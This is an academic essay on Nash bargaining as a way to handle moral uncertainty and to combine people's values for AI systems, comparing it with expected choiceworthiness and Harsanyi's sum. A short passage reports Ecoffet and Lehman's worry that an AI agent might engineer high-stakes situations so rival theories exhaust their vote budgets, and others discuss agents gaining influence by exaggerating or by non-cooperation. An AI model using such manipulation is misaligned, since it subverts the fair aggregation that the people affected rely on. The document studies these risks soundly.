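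Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare two acts, assuming here that the theories share a scale. The first act is worth 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2 if a coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. The second is worth 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2 however the coin lands. With equal credence in the two theories, both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. With a fallback of zero, the weighted product is 1.5 for the first act, because its average value is 1.5 on each theory, and √2, or about 1.41, for the second. (The 2019 draft gives the base-2 logarithms of these products, 0.58 and 0.5.) The bargaining rule is therefore averse to risk about which theory is right, but neutral about ordinary risk, such as the coin.

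Suppose James is dividing a charity budget between fighting poverty and helping animals. He has 60% credence in a theory that favours fighting poverty and 40% in one that favours helping animals, and each further dollar does as much good as the last. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would put the whole budget into one cause unless the two tied, though many people in his position feel they should divide it. With the worst outcomes as the fallback, the weighted Nash solution gives 60% to poverty and 40% to animals. But oddly, it ranks this split equally with a lottery that has a 60% chance of giving everything to poverty and a 40% chance of giving everything to animals, because the two have the same expected utility on each theory.

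Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide the money would be just as happy to draw lots for all of it. If they are right, the rule supports dividing the money, but not for the reason people want to divide it.

### Small credences and high stakes

Bargaining seems to handle fanaticism better than maximizing expected choiceworthiness does. Heiyau is almost sure that insects aren't sentient, but she knows that about 10^19 of them are alive at any time. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she may have to devote nearly all her time and money to insects. Under the weighted Nash solution, the huge number gives the theory that favors helping insects no extra power, because the result doesn't depend on the theory's units. Suppose Heiyau gives that theory 1% credence, she must either help insects or ignore them, and each theory gets its worst outcome if bargaining fails.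 The solution then gives helping insects a 1% chance.

A different fallback can remove this protection. Suppose that, according to the theory with 99% credence, helping insects is somewhat worse than ignoring them and the fallback is a disaster. According to the other theory, the fallback is no worse than ignoring insects. If, on the likelier theory, the gap in value between helping insects and the fallback is more than 99 times the gap between ignoring insects and helping them, the solution is to help insects with certainty. The likelier theory's delegates would lose so much if bargaining broke down that they concede on insects. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this and say it is unclear whether real cases meet it.

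Ignoring the size of the stakes also causes problems in more ordinary cases. Suppose someone is 60% sure that eating meat is fine and has 40% credence in a view on which it is as bad as cannibalism. They only slightly prefer meat to vegetarian food, so it seems sensible to choose the vegetarian meal. But if the theories bargain over this choice alone, the rule gives meat a 60% chance, however wrong eating it is on the second view. The seriousness of the wrong can affect the result only if the theories bargain over other choices at the same time, as in Jenny's case.

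In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below one version of expected choiceworthiness. That version puts theories on a common scale by making each theory's utilities equally spread out across the options, so, like bargaining, it doesn't need a prior comparison between theories. They thought it dealt better with Jenny and James, and saw fanaticism as the most plausible reason to disagree. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they instead call it an open question which approach is better.

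### Giving each theory its own resources

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, prefers a market to a parliament. Each theory controls a share of the person's money and time equal to the person's credence in it, and its delegates can spend that share as they like or trade with the others. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, develops a similar approach in terms of ownership. Dividing resources this way supplies the missing fallback, which is whatever happens if each theory's delegates spend their own share without trading.

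Lloyd's main example is a banker with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. If neither theory's delegates can offer the other anything better, 60% of the donations go to health and 40% to future generations. The weighted Nash solution guarantees this split only if utility is linear in money on both theories. Suppose the health theory is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of health's share of the budget. With the worst outcomes as the fallback, health then gets only 43%. Lloyd objects to such results because he thinks the shares should match the banker's credences.

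Trade matters when the theories would otherwise work against each other. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours a contraception charity. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the utilities are

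- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each side spends its half on its own favourite, the two cancel out and both utilities are zero. If they spend everything on nets, both utilities are 3, which is the Nash solution. The calculation uses no weights because the credences already set each side's share.

If total utilitarianism has 90% credence, its delegates would refuse that deal, because they already get a utility of 8 when the two sides spend separately. But both sides would still gain from a smaller trade. The Nash solution puts about 22% of the money into nets and the rest into fertility, which raises the total utilitarians' utility from 8 to about 8.5 and the other side's from −8 to about −7.1.

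Under this approach, a theory with a tiny credence gets only a tiny budget, which limits both fanaticism and how much morality can require of people. Plant considers someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away much of what they have, and 90% in common-sense morality. This person would give about 10% to charity, or perhaps a little more.

Dividing resources helps less when the choice is all or nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push George in front of it. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires you to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. They propose a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals your credence in it. The delegates have no deal to make, so there is a 10% chance that you push George.

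One of the three authors finds this plausible, but another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they offer a second version in which you do whatever the lottery makes most likely, and George is safe. But when no trade is possible, you end up using the same method that gave Kira the linguine, choosing the option with the most credence behind it however much is at stake.

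## Combining people's values for an AI system by bargaining

Many people may use or be affected by the same AI system, and they disagree about how it should behave. A designer who wants to combine their values by bargaining has to specify the parties, their weights, their fallbacks and their utilities, as in any other bargaining problem.

### Who the parties are

Dan Hendrycks proposed an automated moral parliament in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The AI system would simulate stakeholders with different values, have them deliberate, negotiate and vote, and then follow the result. In his example, utilitarianism has 40% of the delegates, Kantianism 30% and virtue ethics 30%. The utilitarian delegates might want to replace humans with digital life that uses resources more efficiently. The Kantian delegates would refuse to let humans be killed, but wouldn't care about making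 their lives better. The two groups could agree to keep humans alive and make them as well off as possible, which is better for humans than letting either group decide alone.

Hendrycks says a parliament would make catastrophes less likely but would not guarantee a good result. Whether the delegates would make this deal depends on what happens if talks fail, which he leaves open. If the largest group then got its way, the utilitarian delegates would have little reason to compromise.

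In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) instead treat the people affected by a decision as the parties. Their ideal is the Nash solution, with gains measured from what each person would get without cooperating. Working this out usually takes too much effort, so the system chooses among easier methods, such as following a rule or simulating a short negotiation. It picks the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting a term for the effort the method takes. But the amount of effort the system puts in then depends on an arbitrary unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies the product by ten but leaves the effort term unchanged.

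Levine and colleagues tested four models on 240 cases, such as whether to open a collaborator's protected file when the collaborator can't be reached. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules often got these cases wrong. Models told to simulate a negotiation were right almost every time but wrote the longest answers, and letting the models choose between the two methods gave results in between. But the researchers wrote the answer key themselves, based on what they thought the parties would agree to in a negotiation. The test therefore shows that models can carry out the method, but not that the method gives the right answers.

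*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a chatbot and its user as the parties. The model writes out how good each kind of reply would be for each party, and picks the one for which the product of the two values is largest. In training, the reward is the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's. This reward is zero if either party gets nothing, and it favours improvements for whichever party is worse off. Welfare scores of 0.6 and 0.6 earn the same reward as 0.9 and 0.4, even though the second pair has a higher sum. The method improved answer quality by 4.9% and users' satisfaction ratings by 11.3%.

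But the designers made up both welfare scores. Answer quality makes up half of the user's score, and answer length and reasoning time make up the rest. The model's score is 40% answer quality, 20% length and 40% for setting out its game-theoretic reasoning correctly, none of which measures what the model prefers. The model's side also partly represents the company that runs it. Zhu and colleagues change the payoffs when the company charges by the amount of text instead of a flat fee, because it then gains from longer answers.

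Some other training methods draw on Nash's work but don't involve bargaining over people's values. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe "Nash learning from human feedback" as a contest in which two players each try to produce the answer that people would prefer. One player's gain is the other's loss, so they have nothing to bargain over. The training looks for a Nash equilibrium of this contest. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, use a Nash bargaining formula, but the parties are the sentences of an answer. The formula divides a training reward among the sentences, and Chen and colleagues say they chose it for its mathematical properties.

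### How much each party counts

A natural starting point is to weight each person equally, which in the weighted Nash solution gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population. The designer still has to decide whom to include in that population, since an AI system can affect many people who never use it.

There may also be reasons to weight people's preferences unequally. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study whose preferences to collect on a limited budget when training data combines people's real preferences with an AI model's guesses about them. Their method lets the designer give some people more weight based on the system's purpose. For example, the designer of a teaching assistant might give extra weight to students who prefer guided questions to short answers.

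A separate setting gives priority to people whose preferences the data represents badly. It can add up everyone's accuracy scores, add up the logarithms of those scores (equivalent to maximising a product), or move towards considering only the person with the lowest score. Suppose two people score 0.5 and 0.9, and either score could rise by the same small amount. When the scores are added, both improvements count equally. With logarithms, the first person's improvement counts 1.4 times as much, and with the setting used in the main experiments, about 7.5 times as much. These ratios include the 0.5 that the method first adds to each score. With the main experiments' setting and extra weight for a chosen group, collecting real answers to 20% of the questions closed 75–86% of the gap between training on guesses alone and training on real answers alone.

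All these scores measure accuracy on the same scale, so they are easy to compare across people. A designer might still multiply them because this gives priority to the worst off, even though the method's independence from units doesn't matter here.

People may not all need the same agreement. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) ask each person how far they would move from their own values, then form groups that can agree within those limits. In two tests on survey and consultation data, this gave people substantially higher utilities than existing methods did. The approach could work for a chatbot that behaves differently for different groups, but not for a decision that everyone has to share.

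### When every option harms someone

A landfill has to go somewhere, and no site benefits the people who live near it. If the fallback is having no landfill, no agreement makes everyone better off. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) explains why multiplying people's burdens instead of their gains doesn't work. Suppose two people must divide two chores, with burdens of 1 and 9 for one person and 9 and 1 for the other. The sensible division gives each person the easier chore, for a product of 1. Maximising the product gives each the harder chore, for a product of 81. Minimising it gives one person both chores, because the other's burden, and therefore the product, is then zero.

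Shared decisions such as the landfill are harder still. In one of their examples, which we can treat as a choice of site for two towns, the costs are:

| | North's cost | South's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Site 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Cookson and colleagues propose two tests of fairness. Under one, the "bounded-externality core", North can object to a plan if North could spare South completely at less than twice what the plan costs North. Site 1 spares South and costs North 1. Any lottery that includes site 1 costs North more than 0.5, so North can object to it. Only site 2 passes the test, and it gives South its worst outcome.

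The "completion core" gives each group control over a share of the lottery equal to its share of the population. A group can object to a proposed lottery if its members would do better by using their own share, assuming the rest goes to whatever is worst for them. South can therefore insist on at least a 50% chance of site 1, and North on at least a 50% chance of site 2, so the only lottery that neither can object to is a coin toss between the two sites.

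The Nash solution also gives a coin toss if each town's fallback is its own worst site, as it did for each of Jenny's two decisions. Cookson and colleagues' general rule similarly turns costs into benefits before maximising a product. This seems better than multiplying harms, but it works only because someone has replaced the fallback of no landfill with a different one.

### Threats

A party can also improve its position by making disagreement worse for others. In the A/B/C example, where A = (11, 2), B = (8, 4) and C = (2, 6), the Nash solution is B when both fallbacks are zero. Suppose party 1 can make a breakdown cost party 2 6 units:

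| Fallback | Product for A | Product for B | Product for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 22 | 32 | 12 |
| (0, −6) | 88 | 80 | 24 |
| (−1, −6) | 96 | 90 | 36 |

The threat moves the agreement to A, even if carrying it out would also lower party 1's utility by one unit, as in the last row. Party 2 now gets 2 instead of 4, and party 1 never has to carry out the threat. Choosing the option with the largest sum of utilities would remove the incentive to make such threats, because the fallback doesn't affect which option that is.

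This is a bad way to decide whose values an AI system should follow, even though it describes power realistically and Harsanyi's theory of bargaining includes the penalties that players can impose on one another. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion, which seems right, but a designer then has to distinguish a threat to harm others from a refusal to cooperate. One option is to set each party's fallback at what it would get if the others left it alone.

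Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, raised a similar worry about "Nash voting", another method that looks for an equilibrium rather than a bargain. Each moral theory gets a budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. An AI agent acting for one theory might create situations with high stakes for the others, so that they use up their budgets. Ecoffet and Lehman did not test whether this happens.

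### Getting people's utilities, and getting the truth

Developers usually learn people's preferences by asking them to compare two answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work showing that standard training on such comparisons amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option a point for each option ranked below it. In the A/B/C example, party 1 ranks the options A-B-C and party 2 ranks them C-B-A, so each option gets two points. The rankings can't show that B is the Nash solution, because that depends on how strongly each party prefers one option to another. A designer would need to estimate the strength of preferences, by asking about gambles or in some other way, and learn how people value the fallback.

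People may also lie. In the earlier example, Party 1 could gain by understating how much it valued the compromise. An and Du describe a measure called regret, the most someone could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. Designers can train a system to keep regret low, but to measure regret they have to search for the most profitable lie. If the search misses it, the system looks harder to manipulate than it is.

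*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about manipulation. In the study, AI agents represented simulated people in 5,947 discussions about how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Influence was measured by how closely the final budget matched what each person wanted. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating the person's preferred budget in numbers also increased influence. Exaggerated numbers gave agents more influence than no numbers, but less than honest ones. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, so the choice of model can change how much influence a person has.

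Anthis and colleagues then ran a study with 746 people. On average, participants preferred having an agent speak for them in a discussion to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most liked taking part in the discussion themselves best, but the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

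### Which compromise people choose

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's idea of a good compromise is closer to the sum or the product. They asked participants to imagine advising a local health department on three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. The benefits were lower costs, shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives. In one case, the proposals would reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

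| Proposal | Savings for the three groups, in dollars | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum and the third has the largest product. Across 18 cases where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the option with the largest product in 116 of 216 answers. They chose the largest sum in 37 and the remaining option in 63. Random guessing would give about 72 answers for each option.

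Other participants saw charts that showed each proposal as bars whose total area represented the sum, as a box whose volume represented the product, or in both forms. In each of these conditions, 145 to 165 of the 216 answers matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum. Most answers matched the product even when participants saw only the bars, so the charts don't seem to have created the preference.

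As a control, Moore and colleagues included cases where one option had both the largest sum and the largest product. With charts, participants chose that option in 85 to 100 of 132 answers. Without charts, they chose it in only 56, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. The results without charts are weaker evidence because many of those participants may not have followed the numbers.

To check whether people simply dislike inequality, Moore and colleagues compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for differences between groups. They varied the penalty from zero to the point where only equality mattered. Participants preferred the product's choice whenever it differed from the penalised sum's. But at two settings of the penalty, both rules always made the same choice in the cases tested, so the experiment can't distinguish the product from a sum with the right penalty.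 Participants also preferred the product to a rule that considers only the worst-off group.

How often the choice of rule matters depends on the data. Moore and colleagues found that the two rules disagreed in 0.7% of cases from Moral Machine, a survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, and in 1% of another dataset. They report 15% for Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday dilemmas and the values relevant to them, but their counts (1,521 of 98,694) give 1.5%.

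All the participants were adults in the United States. They saw benefits in the same unit for every group, so the experiment didn't test the product's main theoretical advantage, which is that it needs no common unit. Dollars and days also aren't units of utility, so someone who thinks the first $50 saved does more good than the next $50 could add up utilities and still choose the third proposal. The result is therefore stronger evidence against adding up dollars than against Harsanyi's sum of utilities. Moore and colleagues also set the fallback at 1 for every group, which leaves out cases where one group could do without an agreement and another couldn't.

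They gave the same problems to a 2023 version of GPT-4, which also favoured the product when the rules disagreed. But when the rules agreed, it mostly did no better than chance on the main set of cases. That result is now mainly of historical interest. The newer models in Levine and colleagues' study did well at simulating negotiations, but that is a different task from choosing between the two rules.

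### Adding or multiplying

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the main argument for adding people's utilities. The Nash product violates the theorem's conditions because it can rank a coin toss between two outcomes above either outcome.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, defends the Nash product in a series of posts. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) groups Nash bargaining with other methods that maximise the average of a logarithm. He raises the objection about coin tosses himself in *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, he answers it by rejecting the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the basis of expected utility theory. His position is consistent, but a group that tosses a coin between A and C and then applies the same rule to the result will want to toss again, so it has to commit itself to the first toss.

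Garrabrant's weighted product keeps one party from dominating just because its utilities are huge numbers. In *Respecting your Local Preferences*, one part of a person wants to save the world and another wants to play video games. The person might be in any of five worlds, where time spent trying to save the world is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times as effective. The world-saving part has a weight of 2/3, and its utilities are multiplied by an astronomically large number. Maximizing a sum would leave no time for games in any world. The multiplier doesn't affect the weighted product, and the solution is to save the world in the three worlds where it is easiest and play games in the other two. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that this kind of reasoning assumes fallbacks of zero and relies on lotteries. Here the assumption means that each part would get nothing if the two failed to agree,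 and a different fallback could change how the time is divided.

Maximizing the product also protects groups that would otherwise gain almost nothing, but sometimes others lose much more than those groups gain. Suppose one policy gives people in one group 1 extra year of life each and people in an equally large group 30, while a second policy gives everyone 6. The products are 30 and 36, so the second policy wins, even though it gives people in one group 24 fewer years than the first policy would and people in the other only 5 more. We seem able to compare these years between groups, so a supporter of maximizing the sum can reasonably ask why we should ignore the total.

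Adding is harder to defend when there is no obvious common unit, because Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give conditions that determine them. Their method sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, then adds. In the A/B/C example, A and C each total 1 and B totals about 1.17, so B wins, as it does with the product. The method doesn't depend on anyone's original units, but it treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for everyone.

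The method also depends on which outcomes count as the worst and the best. In an example that Peitler and Schlag discuss, the first option gives four children 1,001 toys each, but a fifth child dies. The second gives the four children 1,000 toys each, and the fifth child lives. If the scale covers only these two options, the first wins by 4 to 1. If it also covers the possibility that any of the other children dies, losing one toy barely matters to them and the second option wins. The Nash solution has the same weakness. If the fallback is each child's worse outcome of the two options, the solution is a lottery with an 80% chance of the first option. If the fallback is each child's own death, the solution is to save the fifth child for certain.
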